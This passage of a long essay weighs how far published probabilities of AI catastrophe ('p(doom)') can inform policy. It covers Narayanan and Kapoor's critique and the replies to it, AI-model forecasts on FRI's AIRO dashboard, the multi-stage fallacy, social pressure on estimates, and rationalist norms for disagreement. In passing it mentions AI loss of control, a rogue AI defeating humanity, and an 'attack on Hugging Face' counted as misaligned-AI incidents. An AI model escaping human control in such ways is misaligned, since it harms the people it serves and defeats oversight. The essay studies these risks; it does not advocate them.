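Shendruk took much of her case from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They republished it in 2026 because they thought p(doom) had more influence on policy than ever and no better basis. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. They see three kinds of evidence that a forecaster could offer a skeptic.

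The first basis for an estimate is how often similar things have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect. A coin toss closely resembles earlier tosses, and a country leaving the euro somewhat resembles other broken agreements, but extinction caused by AI is much further from anything on record.

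The second is a tested theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one should strike. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large it must be to darken the skies and ruin farming. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it needs as much as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier, and it can't be used to estimate whether people would lose control. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, held a workshop with 22 experts on what a rigorous model would require, and ended with a list of open questions.

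The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, which a forecaster can support with a record of good forecasts. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. One reason was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe us out. A good record of forecasting elections isn't much reason to trust the same forecaster on extinction.

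They add that a forecaster's track record can hide errors about rare events. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly better, but if each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of scoring higher on a standard measure of accuracy. F and G are equally good at forecasting ordinary events, and luck on those hides the difference on rare ones. So G could overestimate the probability of extinction ten thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

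If forecasters F and G answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough to compare them. It would be quicker to ask G about 500 separate, very unlikely events. If he said 1% for each and was right, about five should happen. If none did, he would probably be overestimating, because a forecaster whose 1% estimates were right would see that result less than 1% of the time. But this would tell us about his p(doom) only if the 500 events resembled an AI catastrophe, so the missing reference class is still the main problem.

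Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict others have to prove their case.

### Why a number isn't a reason

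In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People can ignore an estimate they disagree with until it becomes the basis for a law they have to obey.

Suppose a government bans an open AI model, one that anyone can download and run, and a doctor asks why. Her clinic has been using the model to summarize patients' records without sending them to another company. If an official answers that the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, she has nothing to examine. If the official says instead that testers got the model to help design a virus, and that nobody can recall copies once people have downloaded them, she can ask to see the test or propose an exemption for clinics.

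Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials know what to do with these numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They worry even more about officials who take the number literally. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk can seem to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development, so policy may depend heavily on whether anyone can support the 1% estimate.

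They don't claim that the risk is zero or that forecasters mean to mislead anyone. They largely agree that giving a probability to a unique event can make sense, and they don't object to forecasts of AI risk in academic work or for a company's private decisions. Narayanan even advises FRI's panel of AI experts. They would like more forecasts of things we can check, such as AI's effect on jobs. They also think governments should act, by choosing policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

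### The replies

In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Liron Shapira accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning in their essay, since it allows credences that aren't based on past frequencies. This mostly misses the point, because they accept that people can have such beliefs but object to a government making everyone else live by them.

Aryeh Englander made a better reply in the comments at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high.

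I think Englander is right. A government that allows a company to launch a dangerous system also exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, which was Olle Häggström's complaint about Bostrom's models. Putting the burden of proof on those who want a restriction settles who has to argue first, but it doesn't make the launch safe. An official who declines to act is still assuming that the risk is low enough.

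Governments also have to prepare for some events before there are enough of them to count. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. The comparison is limited, because terrorists have attacked many times and no AI has taken over a country. But to set a price, an insurer must write down how the attack would happen and what it would destroy, and others can then check those assumptions.

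For some policies, a rough lower bound is enough. Suppose the government of a country of 50 million people is considering a safety rule that would cost $1 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone there. If the risk is at least 0.1%, the rule saves at least 500 lives on average, at a cost of no more than $2 million each. Many governments pay more than that per life saved on road safety. The government doesn't need to know whether the true risk is 0.1% or 20%, because it should adopt the rule in both cases.

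She does need some reason to believe the 0.1% estimate. One of the skeptics from FRI's follow-up study, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the group broadly agreed that even 0.1% to 1% is "frighteningly high". The group's median estimate was 0.12%, so even people chosen for their low estimates would mostly support the rule or come close to supporting it. But at least one of them ended with an estimate of 0.0001%, at which the rule would save half a life for its $1 billion.

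In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre prefers not to estimate the risk at all. He thinks pointing to the possibility of extinction should be enough and talk of a precise p(doom) is a distraction. A mere possibility might justify looking into the danger, but it can't justify a costly law, because an alien invasion is also possible and wouldn't justify one.

A lower bound won't settle whether to adopt drastic policies either, such as a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to those decisions.

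### Timothy Gowers tries to make up his mind

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, posted *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) on 16 October. It describes an outsider's attempt to judge the risk. Jacob Tsimerman had won the same medal that summer and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers onto its advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be and thought more people should try to find out.

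He sorts the arguments into layers. The first layer is whatever comes to mind when you first think about the subject, the second is the usual replies, the third is the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when climate deniers repeat a first-layer argument whose answer they could find in two seconds, and he admits that until recently his own arguments about AI were no better. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. He mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. A skeptic now has to answer the usual reply, which is that a chess program beats you without wanting anything in the human sense.

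Gowers also says he avoided the subject because he was afraid of what he might have to do if he came to believe, say, in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He wondered how he would look his small grandson in the face. His account suggests that some people give low estimates, or none, because they would find it too hard to act on a high one. People often question the motives behind high estimates too, suspecting that those who give them enjoy the drama.

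He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. But he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and hopes only to nudge a few readers towards taking the problem seriously. That modest aim is reasonable for an official too. She can ask her advisers which layer their argument belongs to and how the other side replies. But she can't use the layers to determine who is right, because a bad argument can also have an answer to every objection.

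In his one calculation, Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, not a thousandth of the existing risk. His case for the institute depends mostly on what mathematicians can achieve, which is as hard to estimate as p(doom).

### Learning from smaller disasters

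Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example suggests that we might learn something about large AI disasters if we could see how often AI causes small ones. The economist Tim Harford raised this possibility in the Financial Times on 23 September, in a column about FRI's new Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO).

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. FRI uses four of the highest-scoring models on a general index of AI capabilities, which at the launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. FRI repeats this every week and publishes the median. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

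| Event | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | FRI's expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Harford gives the second figure as "less than 5 per cent". He may have looked at a later week's forecast, which is a good reason to record each forecast's date.

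The models also forecast smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. We can check some of these forecasts within a few years. If AI causes far more of these smaller disasters than the models forecast, we should trust their 0.47% estimate less.

But this works for asteroids because small and large ones obey the same physics. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, and it would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people fear. A catastrophe may also have a different cause from the deaths so far. When Kauk asked language models what would be most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, 88% of the answers were loss of control. We learn little about loss of control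 from a self-driving car that hits a child. Small losses of control, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are more relevant, and AIRO tracks incidents of misaligned AI separately.

FRI's case for trusting the models is that in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's own test. According to Epoch AI, the test's questions come from prediction markets and from databases such as Yahoo! Finance. So the models have shown that they can forecast share prices and elections, which is weak evidence that they can forecast an AI catastrophe. The four models also aren't independent of human opinion, because they look things up and may well find the published estimates of the experts they are supposed to supplement. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

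Harford also questions how useful even a perfect forecast would be. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figure might have been exactly right, but they hadn't considered that people would get that power from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, an official who knew the risk was exactly 6% still wouldn't know whether to guard laboratories, power grids or data centers.

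Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to disaster. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper explains how he and other researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did this for terrorism. They imagined an AI-assisted attack that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and asked what kind of model it would involve. They expect either an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because developers already know how to protect a closed model quite well. A government can require those safeguards even if people disagree about p(doom).

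### Forecasts that count on a response

A forecast of catastrophe may be low because the forecaster expects somebody to prevent it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth that everybody is certain we'll deflect. The chance of extinction is then about 0%, but it would be absurd for the space agency to cancel the deflection mission on that basis, since the forecast is low only because of the mission.

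AIRO's 0.47% has the same ambiguity, since it includes the models' predictions of what governments and companies will do by 2030. If a minister dropped a safety bill because of that estimate, news of her decision might lead the models to produce a higher one the following week, but the bill would already have been dropped.

A minister deciding whether to support an AI bill needs only the risk of catastrophe with the bill and the risk without it. Probabilities can therefore be useful for AI policy even though it's hard to define what "doing nothing" means for AI. With an asteroid, you can ask what happens if people do nothing, but AI poses no risk unless people build it, and companies make their products more controllable even without a bill because customers want that.

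The study of 24 risks made this kind of comparison. Under "business as usual", meaning no additional intervention, 18 risks were above 10%. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective measures, only five were. A newspaper could honestly print either number, but the two would give readers very different ideas of the danger. FRI's white paper on AIRO also includes preliminary forecasts under different policies, which should be more useful to a government than the headline figure.

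### Six checks on a published estimate

The table applies six checks to three figures that a reader could have seen in September 2026.

| Check | Hubinger's "more than 10%" | AIRO's 0.47% | The 21.5% in Axios's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm |
| Date | Within the next decade | By the end of 2030 | 2025 to 2030 |
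| Method | Personal judgment | Median of four AI models | Three rounds of expert ratings |
| Track record | None for events like this | Good, but on short-range questions | None for events like this |
| Speaker's interests | Works on safety at a company that sells AI | FRI promotes forecasting, and AI companies made the models | The experts specialize in AI risk |
| Policy assumed | Not stated | Whatever the models expect | No additional intervention |

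The first two checks catch most of the errors in that month's coverage, and a journalist can usually make them in a few minutes by finding the speaker's exact words.

The speaker's interests are easy to misjudge. Shendruk considers it "a safe bet" that someone benefits when AI insiders warn of extinction, and a company may well seem more impressive if its product sounds dangerous. But Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than nuclear war, has also founded an AI company, and he might lose business if the public became afraid of AI. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, so the warning isn't necessarily a confession or a boast. A speaker's interest doesn't show that an estimate is wrong, but it is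 a reason to look for support from someone who doesn't share that interest.

If a published estimate doesn't state which policy it assumes, as Hubinger's doesn't, an official shouldn't supply the assumption herself. She can write to him and ask what his estimate would be if her bill passed, what it would be if the bill failed, and why the two differ. If he can explain the difference, she can give that explanation to the doctor whose model she wants to ban.

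## Norms for disagreeing in good faith

An official who writes to Hubinger wants to know what he really thinks. But he, like almost everyone else she could ask, works among people who have opinions about high and low estimates. If a group makes an answer embarrassing to give, fewer people will tell her that answer than believe it. People on both sides of the argument over AI risk have described this pressure.

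### Six steps and a named fallacy

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has said he felt uneasy because people expected him to accept an argument by Nate Soares. Soares was criticizing estimates that multiply the chances of several steps. One such estimate is in Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which lists six claims that would all have to be true for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and puts the chance of this at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put it at about 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because he hadn't fully corrected for the multi-stage fallacy.

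The standard example of the fallacy is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, a political forecaster. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and got about 2%. Trump's win alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is clearly strong and will probably survive the rest, so Silver should have given him much higher chances at the later stages. Yudkowsky adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

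Six probabilities of 60% multiply to about 5%. If someone avoided high numbers and should have said 70% each time, the answer would be 12%. To reach 77%, each probability would have to be about 96%. So the fallacy could easily explain a doubling of Carlsmith's estimate, but probably not the whole gap between him and Soares. Soares also wrote that the gap was stark enough to imply a real disagreement about AI, and he began with that disagreement.

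In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related worry that Carlsmith's framing may push everyone's estimates down. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. Lifland would rather ask what it would take to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Soares had a serious argument, and the replies he received suggest that people could openly object to it. When he wrote another post about how many things must go right for humanity to survive, one reader complained that it taught newcomers instead of answering informed critics. The reply was that the post was mainly for people who found his view hard to understand. Another reader objected that Soares treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise.

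None of this refutes Sempere, who described an expectation, not a punishment. Once a fallacy has a name, critics may give that name to someone who multiplies six probabilities without explaining which of the six is too low. One critic of a blogger's multi-step estimate granted that he wasn't making the most obvious mistakes, but said that reminding yourself to allow for the earlier steps isn't enough to avoid error. That's true, but it would help the blogger more to hear which number is too low and why.

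### Is the cost of a pause a taboo subject?

A commenter on Bostrom's paper about when to launch superintelligence predicted that it would be received badly because it broke "a major taboo" on LessWrong. The commenter argued that a pause would probably gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that the community avoids weighing this harm seriously.

Some replies support the charge. One reader compared the paper's viewpoint to that of somebody who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others, and called it "deeply sociopathic". Another thought it "quite dishonest" not to warn readers prominently that most people would see the viewpoint that way. Someone thinking of defending an early launch might read these replies and decide to keep quiet.

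But another reader rebuked the first for implying that the view is selfish, since some people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold it. Bostrom pointed out that several of his earlier papers had started from the opposite assumption, that everyone who might ever live counts, and asked whether those deserved the same treatment. Many critics stuck to the substance, asking why the models leave out what people want for their children and why the paper barely covers cryonics, the practice of preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Häggström, who finds the position abhorrent, still discussed the paper in detail.

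Readers also argued at length about the harm of delay, the supposedly taboo subject. One said that a regulator who delays a cure withholds a benefit but harms nobody. The commenter answered that someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint certainly harms the patient. Another reader said that many people on LessWrong live in dread because they expect AI to kill their parents and children soon. The commenter later admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. If so, p(doom) is a crux here, and people who reject the commenter's conclusion may care just as much about the living.

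The subject had also come up on the forum before. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an earlier LessWrong post, covers an interview in which Bostrom worried that people might never build AGI, which he would consider a tragedy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against delay. It says that if AI systems replaced humanity, this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but would not necessarily remove the vast number of future lives on which the usual case for caution depends.

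"Taboo" is therefore too strong a word for the discussion under the paper, though the view is unpopular and some replies were harsh. We can't tell from the discussion who decided to stay out of it. Bostrom also had protection that a newcomer with the same argument would lack, because he helped to found the field. One critic wrote that he would normally be wary of criticizing Bostrom at all.

### Pressure on worried people

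People who fear AI can also have reasons to keep quiet, and sometimes a lot of money is at stake. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause embarrassed him, and OpenAI dropped it. But the threat of losing shares can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

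The following month, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks. Several signed anonymously. Employees may also hold back even when no one has threatened them. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, though he added that Google had acted very responsibly.

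The social pressure on people's estimates varies between workplaces. Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10% under his own name while working at Anthropic. At a company where a senior safety researcher can do that, it may be more awkward to say 0.1%.

In universities, the pressure has often taken the form of ridicule. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A doctoral student who heard this would see that AI risk was a thesis topic to avoid, even without a written rule. The ridicule has probably become less common since Hinton and Bengio began to warn about the risk. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so a worried academic now has many colleagues who share her concern, though she may not know it.

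Officials listen to what their superiors say in public. The US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A civil servant in Washington who privately put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% had a reason to leave that estimate out of a memo. Under a government that campaigned on the dangers of AI, a colleague who put the risk at 0.1% might leave out theirs.

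These examples show that the pressure exists on both sides, but nobody has measured how much it changes people's estimates. A questioner can at least ask about it in private: "What would happen if you told your colleagues your estimate was 1%? What if you said 60%?" If the answer to either is "I'd never hear the end of it", she should be careful with estimates that people in that office give in front of each other.

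### Ten people who say 30%

Respect can distort a group's estimates even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose ten people each privately put the risk at 10%. Vera, whom they all admire, tells them she thinks it's 50%. Each of them moves halfway toward her estimate and reports 30%. A journalist who interviews the ten will find that they agree, but they moved to 30% out of respect for Vera, without thinking further about AI. If the journalist had asked all eleven people before they talked, their average would have been under 14%.

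Even if the ten had started with different impressions, the average of their reports would be less reliable than it looks. Say that the eleven private impressions are equally good and that their errors are independent. Vera's error makes up half of every report, so it also makes up half of the average, while the other people's errors partly cancel out. Statisticians measure this kind of unreliability by the variance, the average squared error. Compared with one private impression, the average of the ten reports has a variance of

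(1/2)² + 10 × (1/20)² = 0.275

The average of *n* independent impressions has a variance of 1/*n*, so the ten reports together are about as informative as 3.6 independent impressions. A thousand such reports would be only as informative as four.

Vera can be misled too. If ten people tell her 30% and she assumes that is their own judgment, she will move towards 30%, although what they actually believed should have moved her towards 10%.

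If Vera knows far more than the others, her opinion may deserve half the weight. But the journalist can't decide that without knowing that Vera's opinion is in every answer.

### Reporting two numbers

The usual remedy is for people to report their own impression separately from the view they reach after deferring to others. Each of the ten could say, "My own impression is 10%. Having heard Vera, I'd act on 30%." EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to discussions in 2008 and notes that Gregory Lewis later called the two views "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Hinton has given both kinds of figure, above 50% for his own impression and 10–20% after deferring to others.

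Your own impression can include reasons you learned from other people, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. If Vera persuaded the ten with an argument, 30% would be their own impression. Their estimates still wouldn't be fully independent, because a flaw in her argument would make all ten wrong.

One effective altruist's own impression is that a permanent dystopia may well be more likely than extinction. Few people who have studied the subject seem to agree, so he shifts his view towards theirs when he makes career decisions. He still sometimes mentions his own impression, because otherwise the community could become too certain and too uniform in its views.

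People can also leave too much out of their own impression. One LessWrong writer says he fails whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, so in that sense his p(doom) is 100%. He wants people to use this figure if they are averaging estimates, though his overall estimate is much lower because he allows for his ignorance. A reader replied that a broader estimate needn't come from other people's opinions. The reader bases theirs on comparisons such as humans meeting Neanderthals, or the first governments that trained a standing army and had to worry about a coup. The reader is right, and the writer's doubts about his imagination are also part of his own view, so he should report his estimate after allowing for those doubts but before adjusting for what others think.

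### Whom to follow

Most people can't spend weeks studying AI risk, and it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed view of every question that affects their decisions. A nurse deciding whether to support a safety law can reasonably follow someone who has studied the risk. If she says "I'm going by Hinton's 10–20%", listeners will know that the estimate isn't her own and won't count her as a second expert.

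It's harder to know how far to trust your own community. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they had the same beliefs before seeing any evidence, both follow Bayes' rule, and these facts are common knowledge between them. When people go on disagreeing in public, at least one of these conditions fails. *Ingroup Deference* builds on this result to work out when members of a community should trust each other more than outsiders.

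Whether someone should move towards her community's view or towards outsiders' depends on how the community formed its view. If its members started with ordinary views and changed them after research that outsiders haven't done, she has a reason to move towards the community. If they held unusual views from the start, she should move towards the outsiders. Otherwise the community may become an echo chamber. According to the post, this happened to environmentalists who came to consider nuclear power more dangerous than most experts do.

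Suppose the staff of a safety organization typically put the risk of AI catastrophe at 40%. If most of them said 5% before they studied the subject, their change of mind is evidence about the risk. But if most already said 40% before they applied for the job, the figure mainly reflects who applies. A visitor can find out which is true by asking staff what they used to think.

One commenter objected that even effective altruists' original leanings deserve some trust, because they were open to science-fiction possibilities from the start and such possibilities have since been coming true. The reply was that outsiders can see this record too, so an effective altruist would need some reason to think she can judge it better than they can.

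The same commenter thinks deference often leads to bad decisions, and gives an example. You think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, and the experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you trust yourself and the experts equally and average each figure separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if you're right and $10 if they are, which averages to $455.

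The second calculation is correct, and it still gives the experts half the weight. So the example shows the problem with deferring on one number at a time. A donor makes the same mistake as the first calculation if she averages her p(doom) with an expert's, then multiplies the result by her own guess about how much a project would help. She should instead estimate the project's value once with all her own numbers and once with all the expert's, then average the two results.

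### Written rules and their critics

Many regular users of LessWrong call themselves rationalists, and some have tried to write down how to argue well. Duncan Sabien gives ten guidelines in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*. He listed about a dozen people whose way of arguing he admires and wrote down what they do more often than other people do. Rob Bensinger then published his own ten norms in *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*.

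The two lists overlap a good deal. Under both, people should separate what somebody said from what they infer about it, and say how confident they are. Sabien describes a group that agreed there was "a very real chance" of some outcome. Later interviews showed that one member had meant 20% and another 80%.

Sabien and Bensinger also both ask for some generosity. Sabien wants people to behave as if the other person is trying to find the truth, and to give them a couple more chances than they normally would, because he thinks misunderstandings and small lapses far outnumber real bad faith. Bensinger prefers forgiveness to punishment, wants people to reward each other for changing their minds, and suggests arguing by default as if you were on the same side, though he doesn't ask anyone to assume others are honest.

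Sabien's guideline about letting people restate their points would have helped in the comments on Bostrom's paper. One critic wrote that Bostrom hadn't seriously considered medical advances that don't depend on superintelligence. The commenter who had complained of a taboo replied that the paper has a section on this, and accused the critic of attacking an invented version of the paper. The critic apologized and objected instead that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are. This was a much better objection, and nobody would have heard it if the critic had given up after the first reply.

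Zack M. Davis criticizes both lists in *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”*. He can see why most of Bensinger's norms help people find the truth, but not why goodwill does. He argues that a group will reach false conclusions if people win arguments by methods that work equally well for true and false claims, but it isn't obvious that rudeness harms anything except the mood. Davis notices that he tends to agree with people he likes while he's talking to them, that the agreement doesn't last, and that rewarding him for "updating" would make this worse.

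Davis also defends debate. In a courtroom, each side has an incentive to find the other's mistakes, and the jury hears both. Friends trying to be cooperative may let through mistakes that an opponent would have caught. But he recognizes that debaters rarely change their minds and that a defense lawyer has no reason to volunteer evidence that helps the prosecution.

His last complaint is that people argue as if they were on the same side when they aren't. He says this is a kind of deception, and that it hides conflicts people ought to discuss. When an AI company talks about risk with someone campaigning for a ban, the company has billions of dollars at stake, and they will understand each other better if they both say so.

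In a later review, one LessWrong user agreed with Davis about goodwill but thought it made perfect sense to write practical rules for truth-seeking discussions. A reviewer of Bensinger's list objected to the idea that every argument should get a counter-argument. The reviewer would happily see a bad law repealed without anyone answering every bad argument a lobby keeps producing for it. Similarly, a parliament considering an AI bill has to vote at some point, even if some arguments are still unanswered.

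Rules can also put too much work on critics. Sabien says that people sometimes complain they would never say anything if it took that much effort, and that the answer is often "correct, thank you". But suppose an engineer spots a serious mistake in a safety report in two minutes and would need an hour to write a comment that meets every guideline. If she says nothing, the mistake stays in the report. "Page 4 is wrong, the test never ran" is a useful comment even if it's curt. One reader of Sabien's list compared it to a sign in a shared garden, put up by somebody with no power to enforce it. Regulars know they can ignore the sign, but newcomers will think they have to obey it.

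Appeals to good faith can turn into accusations as well. By January 2026 the dispute had become personal, and *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* includes a passage saying that Davis wouldn't know how to cooperate even if he wanted to. Under Sabien's tenth guideline, people should hold themselves to the highest standard when making this kind of claim about another person's thinking.

Civility is worth having because people who expect abuse will stop giving awkward estimates. But it should apply to how people speak, and shouldn't oblige anyone to treat a weak argument as strong. If a group of friends all give similar estimates, they could ask one of them to argue against the estimate, as an opposing lawyer would in court.

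### Labels

"Doomer" usually means someone who is pessimistic about AI, but people disagree about how pessimistic. One critic of the word had thought it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but heard several different definitions when asking around at a party. The word also resembles "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss older people's views. Outsiders seem to use "doomer" more often than the people it describes do.

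The critic mainly worries that a label turns an opinion into an identity. Someone who puts the risk at 60% can lower it to 30% after reading a good paper, but someone labeled a doomer may feel that making the same change means leaving their friends.

The critic suggests "AI pessimist" as a shorter neutral term, but it has problems too. One LessWrong commenter who calls himself a pessimist dislikes it when people treat this as a character flaw instead of a considered opinion. He compares himself to the captain of a school football team that has to play top professionals. The captain should try everything he can think of to win, but he would be silly to expect to.

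Labels for the other side cause similar trouble. Sabien points out that a word may fit someone in three respects out of seven, and listeners will assume the other four. Dean Ball opposes a ban on superintelligence, so people might call him an accelerationist, but he has also said he could be open to requiring guarantees from AI companies based on tests. Saying "Ball opposes a ban and puts the risk at about 0.01%" takes only a few more words, and he could confirm or correct it.

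People can choose a label for themselves. When an interviewer brought up "doomer", Coxon explained what he would mean by it before accepting it, so viewers knew what he was agreeing to.

### Questions about motive

Some disagreements come from conflicting interests rather than different views of the evidence. One LessWrong writer gives the example of a man who has stolen a loaf of bread and tells a policeman that he hasn't. They seem to disagree about what happened, but the thief knows he took the bread and is lying to stay out of jail. A rule against ever mentioning motives would mostly help people who lie like this.

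Motives matter most when you have to take someone's word. If an AI company's safety chief puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and asks people to trust him, it's fair to ask whether he owns shares in the company. If he publishes a test that anyone can repeat, his shares matter much less. Tim Tyler's remark about MIRI's reliance on donations was a fair point about how far to trust its estimates, but it didn't show whether MIRI's arguments were wrong.

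In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader doubted that companies were racing to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, and suggested prestige and profit as better explanations. He may well be right about their motives, but this doesn't answer the argument about the harm of delay, because greedy people can develop a cure, and patients would still die if it came ten years late.

The same question applies to people you agree with. A safety researcher's salary may depend on donors who think the risk is high, just as the value of an engineer's shares may depend on investors who think it's low.

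Someone's interest in a conclusion isn't enough to justify accusing them of lying. Sabien suggests starting from what you saw. "He's a liar" might become "I've seen him say false things in support of his point three times, and the last time he had already replied to a comment with the correct figures." Other people can check the second version, and he can answer it.

### Do such norms work?

No study appears to have tested whether following Sabien's or Bensinger's list makes people's beliefs more accurate. Sabien's evidence is that people he considers unusually good at discussion behave this way. That doesn't show whether the habits made them good at it, or whether these people are right more often than others.

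The evidence for forming your own view first is somewhat better but indirect, because it comes from an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues that used factual questions.

A kind manner can change minds. In field experiments that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2020, canvassers who listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters reduced prejudice against groups such as unauthorized immigrants for months, while giving arguments alone had no detectable effect. But someone could use the same method to spread a false belief, which is Davis's complaint about goodwill.

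Adversarial collaboration sometimes changes minds, but it takes a lot of patience. Many teams dropped out of a 2019 contest for such collaborations, so people who finish one may be unusually willing to listen.

Two people can do everything right and still disagree, so continued disagreement doesn't prove bad faith. The skeptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still disagreed after learning to state each other's case. Aumann's theorem applies only to people who start from the same beliefs, and these two groups clearly didn't. If Rosa finishes the evening at 30% and Tomas at 1%, but each can explain the other's reasons and name something that would change their own mind, they have done about as well as anyone has so far.

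### A working set of norms

Most of these norms are based on reasoning and a few cases, so people should be willing to drop any that don't help. Someone who breaks a norm may still be right about AI.

| Norm | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Say which step of an estimate is wrong and why, as well as naming the fallacy | The name ends the discussion, and nobody learns which number to change |
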